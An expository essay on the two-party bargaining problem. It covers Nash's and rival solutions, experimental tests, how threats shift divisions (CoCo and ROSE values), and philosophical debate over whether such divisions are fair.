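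*Stability, Fairness and random walks in the bargaining problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) cites an earlier judgement that no powerful argument supports the condition, and a remark by Thomson that economists probably adopted Nash's solution because it is easy to calculate.

But there is a good argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives, based on cases where one party gains options that only it would want. Suppose A and B can each have 1 without conflict, so the feasible set is a square with its outer corner at (1, 1). Every rule in the table selects that corner. Now A discovers further outcomes on the line from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which are better for A and worse for B. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule stay at (1, 1). Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule moves to (1.33, 0.67), so B loses a third of its utility because A has found an option that would leave B with nothing.

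Whether this is unjust depends on whether the best outcome a party could conceivably get gives it a claim to anything. If it does, A makes a concession by settling for 1 when it could have had 2. Those who reject such claims will answer that B would never have agreed to 2, so A has given up nothing it could have had.

Kapeller and Steinerberger compare the two rules in another way. They imagine a divorcing couple who apply a bargaining rule to all their property except a vase, which a court assigns at random. In the model, each trip to court moves the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction. A party who gains from this on average has a reason to keep going back. In their example, player 1 can get at most 1, player 2 can get at most 1 minus half of player 1's utility, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). Nash's rule gives (1, 0.5), and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives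 about (0.73, 0.63). A trip to court gains player 2 about 0.17ε on average under Nash's rule, but only about 0.06ε² under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which is far less when ε is small. Neither rule is stable in their sense. The example also somewhat favours Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, because Nash's solution lies at a corner of the frontier, where random shifts can only move it in player 2's favour.

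### Why rankings are not enough

All these rules use numerical utilities. A sceptic might prefer to use only each party's ranking of the outcomes, without measuring how much more it likes one than another. A rule would then have to pick the same outcome after any change to the numbers that preserves the rankings. Nash's invariance condition doesn't cover some of these changes, such as squaring positive utilities.

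Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no satisfactory two-party rule can do this. As Kıbrıs states the result, the only rules that can are those that let one party take everything and the one that always selects disagreement.

The computing-time example shows why. We can replace A's utility x with x² and B's utility y with √(1 − (1 − y²)²) without changing either party's ranking, because each new utility rises whenever the old one does. The division that gives A a share of x then moves from (x, √(1 − x)) on the graph to (x², √(1 − x²)), which is also on the original frontier. The frontier as a whole therefore stays the same, but every division except the two extremes moves to a different point on it.

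A bargaining rule takes only the feasible set and the disagreement point as inputs. Both are the same as before, so the rule must return the same point, say (0.667, 0.577). But that point used to give A 0.667 of the time, and now it gives A 0.816. The real division has changed, although nobody's ranking has. The same happens to any compromise between the extremes. Splitting the time evenly would avoid the problem, but that rule uses the physical shares, which the utilities don't include.

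Lahiri (1989), in *The Impossibility of Anonymous Ordinal Solutions for two Person Bargaining Problems*, proves the closely related result that no two-party rule based on rankings can both be efficient and treat the parties alike. Shapley gave a reason to expect this in the 1967 version of *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*. Negotiators, he argued, have to decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". The published chapter notes that this argument doesn't rely on probability and that it leaves open some systems between rankings and full numerical utilities.

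Nash uses a party's choices among gambles to measure how badly it wants something, even when the final agreement involves no risk. Shapley's result shows that a two-party rule needs some information beyond each party's ranking of the outcomes, but not that attitudes to risk are the right information to add.

The impossibility does not hold in every case. Thomson notes that an efficient rule based on rankings exists for three or more parties. When the menu of agreements is finite, many such rules exist even for two parties, and Radzvilas (2017) proposes one in *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution*. These rules might suit programs that choose from a fixed list of contracts. But if a rule counts places in each party's ranking, adding several nearly identical contracts can change the result, so whoever writes the menu gains influence over it.

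### How people bargain

Nash meant his solution partly as a description of what rational bargainers would do, and experiments can test the axioms when they are read that way. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews an early test in which Nydegger and Owen (1975) had 30 pairs of undergraduates bargain face to face.

In one experiment, ten pairs of players each split a dollar evenly. Another ten pairs did the same although the rules limited one player to 60 cents. This result agrees with independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would have given the unrestricted player 62.5 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. Invariance to units, together with symmetry and efficiency, requires 30 chips each, but every pair gave 40 chips to the player who valued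 them at one cent and 20 to the other, so both received 40 cents.

These predictions assume that utility is proportional to money. According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on the Stanford website, game theorists found such experiments unpersuasive because the experiments treated everyone's utility function as the same, even though people in the theory being tested differ only in their utilities.

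In 1979 Roth and Malouf got around this by having people bargain over lottery tickets. A player who received 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal cash prize and otherwise got nothing. If the prize has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then a 40 percent chance has a utility of 0.4 by definition, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize only changes the units of utility, so Nash's rule predicts an even split of the tickets, however unequal the prizes are.

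The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged messages without knowing who their opponents were. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When players knew only their own prize (8 pairs), the player with the smaller prize received on average 2.5 percentage points less of the tickets than the other player, which is close to an even split. When they knew both prizes (11 pairs), that player received 34.6 points more, a split of roughly 67 percent to 33. Equal expected winnings would have required a split of 75 to 25, a difference of 50 points. Knowing each other's prizes therefore moved the agreements most of the way towards equal money, although the results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

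When both prizes were $1 and the rules limited one player to 60 percent of the tickets, the average difference between the players' shares of the tickets was within 2 percentage points of zero in both information conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule predicts a difference of 25 points.

The near-even splits between players who didn't know each other's prizes seemed to support Nash's invariance condition, but they could also have come from a habit of equally dividing whatever both players can see. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment separated the two explanations. Forty-six pairs divided chips that had a cash value, and in some games player 1 had to give up two chips for each extra chip player 2 received. Under the invariance condition, Nash's rule predicts about 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2 in these games. Players who knew only the value of their own chips mostly agreed on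 50 each, and the average difference was between 2 and 7 chips. When one player's chips were worth three times as much as the other's and both knew it, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements were at or between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that theorists dispute most, was better supported than the one they mostly take for granted. Limiting player 2 to 60 chips had no significant effect on the agreements, as independence predicts. This support is modest because the limit still allowed an equal division of either chips or money, so a habit of dividing equally would produce the same result.

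People did not insist on equality when it would have wasted tickets. In a further game with equal prizes, one player could receive up to 60 percent of the tickets and the other up to 30 percent, and both could receive their maximum at once. The strict egalitarian rule gives each player 30 percent and wastes the rest. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how agreements depend on which player knows the prizes. According to the Stanford slides, one player could win $20 and the other $5, and the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Information could also make agreement harder. When players were unsure what the other knew, 8 percent of negotiations failed if neither knew the other's prize, and 33 percent failed if only the $5 player knew the other's prize.

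Someone who accepts Nash's conditions can still explain these results. The lottery design measures a player's utility correctly only if the player cares about nothing except its own chance of winning. A player who resents seeing the other win three times as much has different utilities from those the experimenters assigned, and Nash's rule might predict the observed agreements if applied to the true utilities. But then fairness is already part of the players' preferences, so the rule can't explain it.

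## How do threats change the division?

Nash's 1950 solution starts from a disagreement point that neither party chooses. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote Harsanyi and Selten's 1972 distinction between fixed and variable threats. With fixed threats, the nature of the situation determines what happens without a deal. With variable threats, each party can commit itself to a retaliatory strategy, and what both get without a deal depends on the strategies they choose. Nash's 1953 paper deals with variable threats.

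### Choosing the disagreement point

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes Nash's model as a two-stage game. In the first stage, A and B independently commit to threats, which specify what each will do if they fail to agree. A threat can be a single action or a random choice among several. The expected result of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties get the Nash bargaining solution calculated from that point. They always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat, but the threats affect which deal they reach.

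Suppose that in the computing-time example, B can corrupt A's stored files if the talks fail, and A cannot retaliate. Doing so would lower A's utility by 0.2 and B's own by 0.1. If B commits to this threat, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−0.2, −0.1). The rule now maximizes (x + 0.2)(√(1 − x) + 0.1), so A's share of the time falls from 0.667 to 0.64 and B's utility rises from 0.577 to 0.6.

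Whether a threat helps B depends on how much it harms B relative to A. At the original division, a small shift along the frontier gives B about 0.87 units of utility for each unit that A loses. A threat that harms A by 0.2 units therefore helps B only if it harms B by less than about 0.17. At that threshold the division stays the same, and above it A's share goes up.

The threat stage doesn't bring back the problem of too many equilibria, because the second stage always ends on the Pareto frontier, where anything that makes A better off makes B worse off. The choice of threats is therefore strictly competitive, even if the parties' interests partly coincide in the underlying game.

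To see why the answer is unique, suppose that (s, t) and (s′, t′) are both equilibria, meaning that in each pair A's threat and B's threat are best replies to each other. A gets at least as much from (s, t) as from (s′, t), because s is A's best reply to t. A also gets at least as much from (s′, t) as from (s′, t′), because B's best reply to s′ is the one that leaves A with the least. So A does at least as well in (s, t) as in (s′, t′). The same argument with the pairs swapped shows the reverse, so A's payoff must be the same in both equilibria, and so must B's. Nash proved that at least one equilibrium always exists. This supports the commenter's claim that the two-party problem was solved in 1953, at least in the sense that Nash's procedure gives a single answer even when the parties can threaten each other.

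### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nash's model requires binding threats as well as binding agreements. Once talks have failed, B would do better to leave A's files alone and save the 0.1. If A expects this, the threat won't influence A.

Abreu and Pearce offer a reason to expect the same division in a more realistic setting. In their model, two equally patient parties keep playing a game while they negotiate, so their actions affect each other immediately. At any moment they can sign a binding contract that settles the rest of the game. If both are known to be fully rational, a wide range of efficient divisions can be equilibria.

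Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each party is a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy, such as always demanding the same amount. Rational parties gain by imitating these types, and each waits for the other to give in. Suppose one possible type demands its payoff from Nash's threat model, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's threat until the other side concedes. A party can then secure almost all of that payoff by imitating this type. As the chance of stubborn types shrinks toward zero, each party's payoff approaches the one in Nash's model.

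This result depends on the binding contracts. Without them, neither party can guarantee the other a particular share of the future gains, and many divisions remain possible. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) develops a suggestion Nash made but didn't pursue about how to choose among equilibria. Abreu and Pearce apply it to repeated games with contracts, where they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's original model.

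### When the parties can pay each other

Utility is transferable if the parties can pay each other in something that both value at the same constant rate, such as money. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate the effect of transferable utility using two hot-dog vendors. Every day, each vendor chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and if they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The beach is better for each vendor whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn $300 and $100.

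If the vendors can't pay each other, under Nash's rule they toss a coin for the beach, and vendor 1 gets $420 on average and vendor 2 gets $140. If they can, vendor 1 should always take the beach and vendor 2 the airport, because that gives the highest possible total, $680. Vendor 1 earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160, so they end up with $440 and $240. Each gets $140 more than if both had gone to the beach.

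Side payments also remove most of the disagreement among bargaining rules. They turn the frontier into a straight line on which every dollar one party gives up goes to the other. Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the egalitarian rule then all split the surplus equally. Every point on the line satisfies the relative utilitarian rule, so that rule doesn't single out the equal split.

If M is the largest total the parties can reach and (dA, dB) is the disagreement point, an equal split of the surplus gives A

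(M + dA − dB)/2.

Threats can change only the difference dA − dB, which A wants to be as large as possible and B wants to be as small as possible. That is a zero-sum game, so it has a minimax value, meaning an amount that A can guarantee and that B can prevent A from exceeding. A's final payoff is therefore

½ × max(uA + uB) + ½ × minimax(uA − uB),

where the minimax value is the one A gets in a contest over the difference in payoffs. B gets the rest of the total. Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They interpret it as the sum of two games, a team game in which both parties receive the average of their payoffs and a contest in which each tries to outdo the other. The vendors get $340 each from the team game, and vendor 1 wins $100 from vendor 2 in the contest.

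For two parties with side payments and complete information, the variable-threat solutions that Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal proposed separately all agree with the CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai also prove that it is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties' values add up to the largest possible total.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to one party's payoffs in every outcome adds the same constant to that party's value.
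- Payoff dominance: if one party's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, its value must not be lower.
- Redundancy: adding an action that is equivalent to a random mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
- Monotonicity in actions: a party that gains an extra action must not end up with less.

These solutions agree because payoffs are treated as amounts of money. This requires the parties to be indifferent to risk and able to make binding deals that include payments. Payoff dominance also compares one party's dollars directly with the other's.

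### Why it pays to own a weapon

The vendors' threats are simply what they would do without a deal. In other games, the best threat is something a party would never otherwise do. Suppose that only Bob can act and that Alice's only power is to pay him. Bob has three options, with payoffs in dollars and Alice's listed first:

- A joint plan gives (6, 2).
- A selfish plan gives (1, 4).
- An attack gives (−6, 3).

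The joint plan has the largest total, 8, so Bob should carry it out under any efficient agreement, and the two only have to settle how much Alice pays him. Bob's best threat is the option that minimizes Alice's payoff minus his own. This difference is 4 for the joint plan, −3 for the selfish plan and −9 for the attack, so he threatens to attack. Alice's CoCo value is therefore (8 − 9)/2, or −0.5. Bob gets 8.5, so Alice pays him 6.5.

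If the attack weren't available, Bob would threaten to carry out the selfish plan, and the result would be (2.5, 5.5). Having the attack available therefore gains Bob 3, even though he never uses it. It also leaves Alice worse off than if they hadn't negotiated and Bob had just pursued his own interests, which would have given her 1.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that a society that divided its gains by the CoCo value would reward everyone for inventing worse and worse ways to hurt each other. If one party develops a way to harm the other that costs nothing to use, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the CoCo value entitles the first party to $500.

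Anyone who rejects this result has to reject one of the five axioms, and Kalai and Kalai's proof helps show which one. Adding 0.5 to all of Alice's payoffs and subtracting 8.5 from all of Bob's simplifies the numbers. The CoCo value becomes (0, 0), the attack's payoffs become (−5.5, −5.5) and the largest total becomes 0. If Alice then gets a button that produces (0, 0) whatever Bob does, she can't be worse off, by monotonicity. The largest total hasn't changed, so Bob can't be better off.

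The next step removes all of Bob's options except the attack. By monotonicity, this can't make him better off either. The only outcomes left are (−5.5, −5.5) and (0, 0), and Bob does as well as Alice in both, so payoff dominance requires his value to be at least as high as hers. (The axiom as stated needs a strictly higher payoff, but raising Bob's payoffs by a tiny amount meets this condition.) Since their values add up to 0, Bob must get at least 0. Neither change could have raised his value, so he must also get at least 0 in the original game. A similar argument shows that Alice must get at least 0, so both get exactly 0.

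Diffractor objects to the step that takes away Bob's other options. If Bob had no choice but to attack, it would be reasonable for Alice to accept a large loss to avoid the attack, but that doesn't mean she should accept the same loss when he could easily do something else. Diffractor therefore rejects monotonicity in actions and gives the game of Chicken as an example, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

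One commenter on the post defended disagreement points based on threats, arguing that such threats aren't always absurd hypotheticals. An agent that can choose its whole policy in advance may do best to commit to a harsh response if bargaining fails, because the commitment improves the deal and the agent never has to follow through. The commenter also suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what actually happens when negotiations fail, but admitted that this is hard to observe if the parties always reach agreement.

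### A division that ignores the weapon

An alternative is to start from what Bob would do if he cared only about his own payoff and had no deal to influence. This selfish plan gives (1, 4) and leaves a surplus of 3. Splitting the surplus equally gives (2.5, 5.5), whether or not the attack is an option. Diffractor considered a more general version, in which the parties start from a joint plan that neither would want to abandon alone and split the surplus from there. Most games have many such plans, and choosing among them is another bargaining problem.

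Even when there is only one, this method can make the result depend on tiny differences in preferences. Suppose the attack gave Bob 4.01 instead of 3. He would then slightly prefer it to the selfish plan, so the disagreement point would move from (1, 4) to (−6, 4.01). An equal split of the surplus would leave Alice with about −1 and Bob with about 9. A tiny increase in how much Bob enjoys attacking, from just below 4 to just above it, would raise his payoff by about 3.5, so the method would reward him for learning to enjoy hurting Alice. It also fails continuity, the requirement that small changes in payoffs have only small effects on the division.

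In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, which avoids both problems in this example. When only Bob can act, the ROSE value gives him the most he could get by acting alone, and Alice keeps the rest of the largest total. Bob's best option is worth 4 to him, so Alice pays him 2 to carry out the joint plan, and both get 4. In practice she might add a cent to give him a reason to accept. The attack makes no difference as long as it gives Bob less than 4. If it gives him 4.01, his payoff rises by only 0.01.

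| Rule (payoffs to Alice, Bob) | No attack | Attack gives (−6, 3) | Attack gives (−6, 4.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash 1953 and CoCo | (2.5, 5.5) | (−0.5, 8.5) | (−1.005, 9.005) |
| Equal split from Bob's best option | (2.5, 5.5) | (2.5, 5.5) | (−1.005, 9.005) |
| ROSE | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (3.99, 4.01) |

The central requirement behind this proposal is threat resistance. Suppose each party gets buttons that destroy some of the other parties' utility or its own. Pressing a button has no other effect on utility, its strength can vary, and a party can press it alongside any action. Threat resistance requires that the division stay exactly the same however strong the buttons are.

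In games where only Bob can act, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies threat resistance and four other axioms. The first three are that the division is efficient, that each party gets at least its maximin value (the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does), and that adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing. The fourth, monotonicity, is that Bob never loses by gaining actions. Monotonicity is less objectionable here than in the CoCo proof, because it applies only to Bob and Alice can respond to his options only by paying him.

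The proof builds up a larger game and then removes the additions:

1. Start with a game in which Bob can choose only the joint plan, (6, 2), or a new button that gives (4, 4). Bob can guarantee himself 4 by pressing the button. Alice gets at least 4 whatever he does. The largest total is 8, so the only acceptable division is (4, 4).
2. Give Bob the power to destroy any amount of Alice's utility or his own, up to some high limit. By threat resistance, the division is still (4, 4).
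3. Add the selfish plan and the attack. Bob could already produce (1, 4) by pressing the button and destroying 3 of Alice's utility. He could produce (−6, 3) by destroying 10 of hers and 1 of his own. Both plans duplicate something he could already do, so the division is still (4, 4).
4. Remove the button and the power to destroy utility. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than 4. He still has the selfish plan, so he can't get less than 4 either. By efficiency, Alice gets the other 4.

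This leaves the original game. The same steps work for any game in which only Bob can act, because every option that gives Alice less than her ROSE value gives Bob no more than his.

### When both parties can act

To extend the rule to two active parties, Diffractor imagined a random draw for who commits first. Suppose A commits to an action a, which may be a random mixture. B sees the probabilities but not the action that results from them. Left alone, B would choose whatever reply is best for B. A can instead pay B just enough to choose the reply with the largest total. The surplus A can extract in this way is

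E_A = max over a of [max over b of (uA + uB) − max over b of uB],

where b is B's reply. B then offers to guarantee A this amount if both carry out the plan with the largest total of all, M, and keeps the remaining M − E_A. If B commits first, B gets E_B, which has the same formula with the roles reversed, and A gets M − E_B. Averaging the two cases gives A

½ × M + ½ × (E_A − E_B),

and B gets the rest. In the example with Alice and Bob, E_A and E_B are both 4, so the order makes no difference.

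The formula resembles the CoCo value, except that the parties compete over how much surplus each can extract instead of how far ahead of the other each can finish. Destroying the other party's utility doesn't help a party extract more. A can extract the total minus what B could get by refusing to cooperate. If A commits to destroying 10 units of B's utility whatever B does, both amounts fall by 10, so the difference stays the same.

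Under the general rule, a player can get less by having more actions available. The rule is therefore not monotonic in actions, as Diffractor's objection to the CoCo value requires. Suppose Alice has a button, like the one in the CoCo proof, that produces (−0.5, 8.5) whatever Bob does. The ROSE value gives Bob 8.5 if he can only attack, but 6.25 if he gets his other two plans back.

The author had no equally satisfying proof that this is the only acceptable rule when both parties can act. According to a later note, the proof for the one-sided case can be adapted, but it then needs axioms that are not obvious enough to settle the matter.

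### The baker's profit

A reader of the proposal raised a more basic objection. Suppose Bob is a baker who has already made some bread, which he can either give to Alice or throw away. Neither option is worth anything to him, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him only a cent, however much she wants the bread. The reader asked how an honest baker could then make a profit.

The reader also suggested a partial answer. If the ingredients cost $1, Bob can phone Alice before he bakes, and she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can agree to pay either $1.01 regardless or $2.02 only if she wants it. An advance contract like this covers Bob's costs, but his profit is still a cent.

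Sunk costs are only part of the problem. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can either do nothing, which leaves both with $0, or give up $1 so that the other earns $3. The CoCo value gives each player $1. The ROSE value repays the first player's $1 and gives the other the entire $2 gain, although only the first player could create it.

This happens because threat resistance treats refusing to help someone the same as harming them. If the bread is worth $3 to Alice, throwing it away has the same result as giving it to her and then destroying $3 of her utility. A rule that ignores Bob's power to destroy Alice's utility must therefore also ignore his power to withhold the bread. Most people would regard a baker who refuses to work for nothing very differently from one who threatens his customers, but that difference doesn't appear in the payoffs.

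The result also depends on how the sale is modeled. If a seller values an item at $5, a buyer values it at $13, and they trade only if both name the same price, the ROSE value sets the price at $9 and splits the gain equally. Here the seller can commit to a price and leave the buyer to accept it or go without. The baker, by contrast, can only choose whether to hand over the bread, and payment isn't one of the moves in that game.

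### Several answers, and threats with conditions

Without side payments, there may be more than one ROSE outcome. The slope at any point on the frontier gives an exchange rate between the two parties' utilities, which is how much B gains for each unit A gives up. A point is a ROSE outcome if the ROSE value for transferable utility, calculated at that point's exchange rate, is the same point. In a standard bargaining problem, this means that both parties fall equally far short of their highest possible utilities, measured at that rate.

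In the computing-time example, the only such point gives A 0.556 of the time. B's threat to corrupt A's files doesn't change that share, although it reduced A's share under Nash's rule. The disagreement point matters only if it limits how much one party can ask for before the other would rather walk away.

But in a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9), (0.9, 0.5) and (1, 0), the points (0.5, 0.9), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.5) all meet the ROSE condition, so A could get 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Diffractor tentatively suggested treating the choice among these points as a new bargaining problem and repeating the process until little is left to argue about, but was unsure what the disagreement points in those later rounds should be.

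Threat resistance also covers only unconditional threats, which do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose Alice has $10 that she can keep or give to Bob, and Bob can do nothing to her. Under the ROSE value, she keeps all of it. If Bob gets a button that costs Alice $100 when pressed, whatever she does, she still keeps all $10 under the ROSE value, but under the CoCo value she would pay him $50.

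Now suppose the button costs her $100 only if she keeps the money. If Bob commits first to pressing it, Alice's best reply is to hand over the $10, so the surplus he can extract rises from $0 to $10. The ROSE value then gives them $5 each, so Bob gains $5 from a pure threat. He wouldn't gain more by increasing the harm to $1,000, because his profit depends on how much he can demand from Alice, not on how badly he can hurt her. The author expected that if both parties developed threats like this, the result would approach an even mixture of each party getting everything it wants.

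In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a rule that seemed to resist conditional threats as well, but it turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor then described another candidate that provably avoids the problem, and added that much of the work on it remained.

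## Is the two-party solution fair, or only a measure of bargaining power?

Nash's analysis of threats gives two parties a single answer, but that answer rewards each of them for the harm it could do to the other, which makes it hard to accept as fair. The British philosopher Braithwaite (1955) nevertheless used the mathematics of bargaining to settle a question of fairness in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, are neighbors, and each spoils the other's music when they play at the same time. Braithwaite asked how they should share the evenings.

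### The trumpeter's advantage

His answer was 26 evenings for Matthew to every 17 for Luke. The following utilities fit the story and lead to the same division.

| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Suppes (1958) traces the method mainly to Raiffa in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. The method needs a common unit of utility. To set one, Braithwaite assumed that each musician would gain the same amount by switching from the strategy that best protects his own payoff to the one that best limits the other's, while the other keeps to his own protective strategy. With the numbers above, one unit of Matthew's utility is then worth 0.8 units of Luke's.

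The musicians then compete over the difference between their utilities, as in the CoCo value. Each does best in this contest by playing, whatever the other does, so both play and the difference is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. The arbitrator looks for an efficient division with the same difference. If Luke plays alone on a share t of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, the difference is −4 + 8.6t, which equals −0.6 when t is 17/43.

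If failed talks led to silence instead of noise, the difference would be 1.2 and the same calculation would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Matthew comes out ahead when failed talks lead to noise only because he prefers noise to silence and Luke doesn't. With these utilities, Nash's 1953 procedure gives Luke an even smaller share, one evening in 14.

The political philosopher Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that a taste for noise is no reason to give someone more evenings to play. He changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing, while Luke plays violin sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is then fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness".

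The drummer case is a problem for other methods besides Braithwaite's. Matthew already gets his best possible outcome by drumming every evening, so Luke has nothing to offer him unless Luke can pay. Any rule that leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal therefore gives Luke no evenings. A rule designed to ignore threats doesn't help Luke either, because Matthew isn't drumming as a threat and would do it even if Luke moved out.

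Rawls argued that nobody can analyse fairness by starting from a particular case and taking the parties' preferences and relative positions as given. He imagined people agreeing in advance on principles for judging one another's complaints. These principles would bind them in future situations they couldn't foresee, so nobody could tailor a principle to his own advantage. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls extended the objection to political power, wealth and native endowments.

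A defender of the mathematics can answer that the fault lies in the disagreement point, because the calculation for the drummer assumes that he may make as much noise as he wants. If Luke had a right to quiet, Matthew would have to bargain for his evenings, and the same rules would give Luke a share. I think this answer is correct, but a defender who gives it concedes most of Rawls's point, because no axiom of bargaining theory determines who has a right to quiet. Rawls's procedure doesn't produce a number of evenings either. He thought the parties would start from equality and allow inequalities that benefit everyone, but he said he wasn't offering a proof.

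The political theorist Brian Barry made a related criticism of theories that treat justice as mutual advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, if the disagreement point reflects the parties' relative strength, there is very little room for redistribution, and someone who has nothing to offer and can do no harm has no claim on the others.

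Writing about how families divide work and food, the economist Amartya Sen accepted that a party with more to fear from a breakdown will probably get a worse deal, but found it odd to call this just. He also objected to relying on the parties' utilities, because people who have long been deprived may come to accept their position and ask for little. A rule based only on their preferences will then give them little, however badly off they are. Sen also thought the outcome depends on who is seen as contributing to the household, and paid work is more visible than cooking.

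### Prediction and arbitration

A defender can avoid these objections by treating the solution as a prediction rather than a moral claim, but its record as a prediction is mixed. Rawls himself did not object to game theory as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave. In the experiments described earlier, however, people moved towards equal amounts of money once they knew each other's prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* adds that reason often doesn't single out one outcome, and that precedent and salience (how much an outcome stands out) matter more than the standard theory allows.

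The solution could instead be interpreted as an arbitrator's advice. An arbitrator who can't enforce a decision has to offer each party at least what it could get by walking away, so the division has to depend partly on bargaining power. This is a good reason to respect the disagreement point, but it shows only that the parties would accept the division. A court with the power to enforce its decision could ignore Matthew's threats.

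Braithwaite couldn't avoid the problem in either of these ways, because he was trying to explain what fair play means. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that the geometrical arguments for the common unit would persuade the two bachelors. He was very sceptical of proposals for a "natural" unit of utility unless they follow from simple principles that don't assume it.

### Gauthier's attempt to get morality out of bargaining

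In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended the much stronger claim that moral principles are the terms on which rational agents would agree to cooperate. He also argued that such agents would keep to those terms even when they could gain by breaking them, as long as they were dealing with others who also kept to them.

Gauthier's bargaining rule is called minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get without pushing the other below the starting position. If a party's claim is worth m to it, its starting position v and the proposed outcome u, its relative concession is

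(m − u)/(m − v).

The rule chooses the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the computing-time example, Nash's division requires A to concede 0.333 and B to concede 0.423. Giving B more time reduces B's concession and increases A's, so the larger concession falls until the two are equal. This happens when A gets 0.618 of the time and both concede 0.382.

That is also Kalai and Smorodinsky's division, because a party's relative concession and the fraction of its largest possible gain that it receives always add up to 1. Making the concessions equal and as small as possible therefore makes the fractions equal and as large as possible. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) states the same equivalence in terms of relative advantage. The dispute over independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore also applies to Gauthier's rule, and a rational agent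 who accepts that condition has no obvious reason to choose his rule over Nash's.

Gauthier's more distinctive idea is that the starting position should satisfy what he called the Lockean proviso, which forbids parties to improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction. Parties may still worsen someone else's position when that is necessary to avoid worsening their own. The proviso replaces two starting positions that Gauthier rejected, the result of unrestrained conflict and the result of carrying out threats. In the earlier example where B could corrupt A's files, B's threat would no longer count, and the starting position would stay at (0, 0).

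He defends the proviso by arguing that a deal based on force won't last. In a hypothetical case quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about the book, someone seizes the products of another's labour and then proposes a deal. The victim replies, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

Resisting deals built on seizure works only if the victim can withstand the consequences of refusing. Gauthier held that the proviso is rational for those who expect to benefit from cooperation, so an agent strong enough to take what it wants has no reason to accept it. The argument is much better between agents that need each other's willing cooperation. An agent known to resist such deals gives others less reason to seize anything.

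For the musicians, the proviso seems to rule out bargaining from the outcome where both play, because when Luke is already playing, Matthew hurts them both by joining in (he gets 2 himself instead of 3). But it doesn't settle where to start instead. Without a neighbour, Luke would get 7 and Matthew 10, and they can't both have that. The drummer does even better under the proviso, which on a natural reading lets him keep drumming, because giving up an evening would leave him worse off than if Luke didn't exist.

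Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that bargaining passes any unfairness in the starting position on to the outcome, and that in Gauthier's theory rights are the basis of the agreement, not something the parties agree on. Much of the outcome's fairness therefore depends on what is settled before the bargaining starts. The parties also know their talents and social advantages and bargain on that basis, which is what Rawls objected to.

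### Norms that choose among equilibria

The economist Ken Binmore and others start from repeated dealings between ordinary people who are not perfectly rational. Many such situations have several equilibria, and people use a fairness norm to know which one to expect. The game of secret demands, for example, has many equilibria, and people who share a norm of splitting evenly would expect the one where each demands half.

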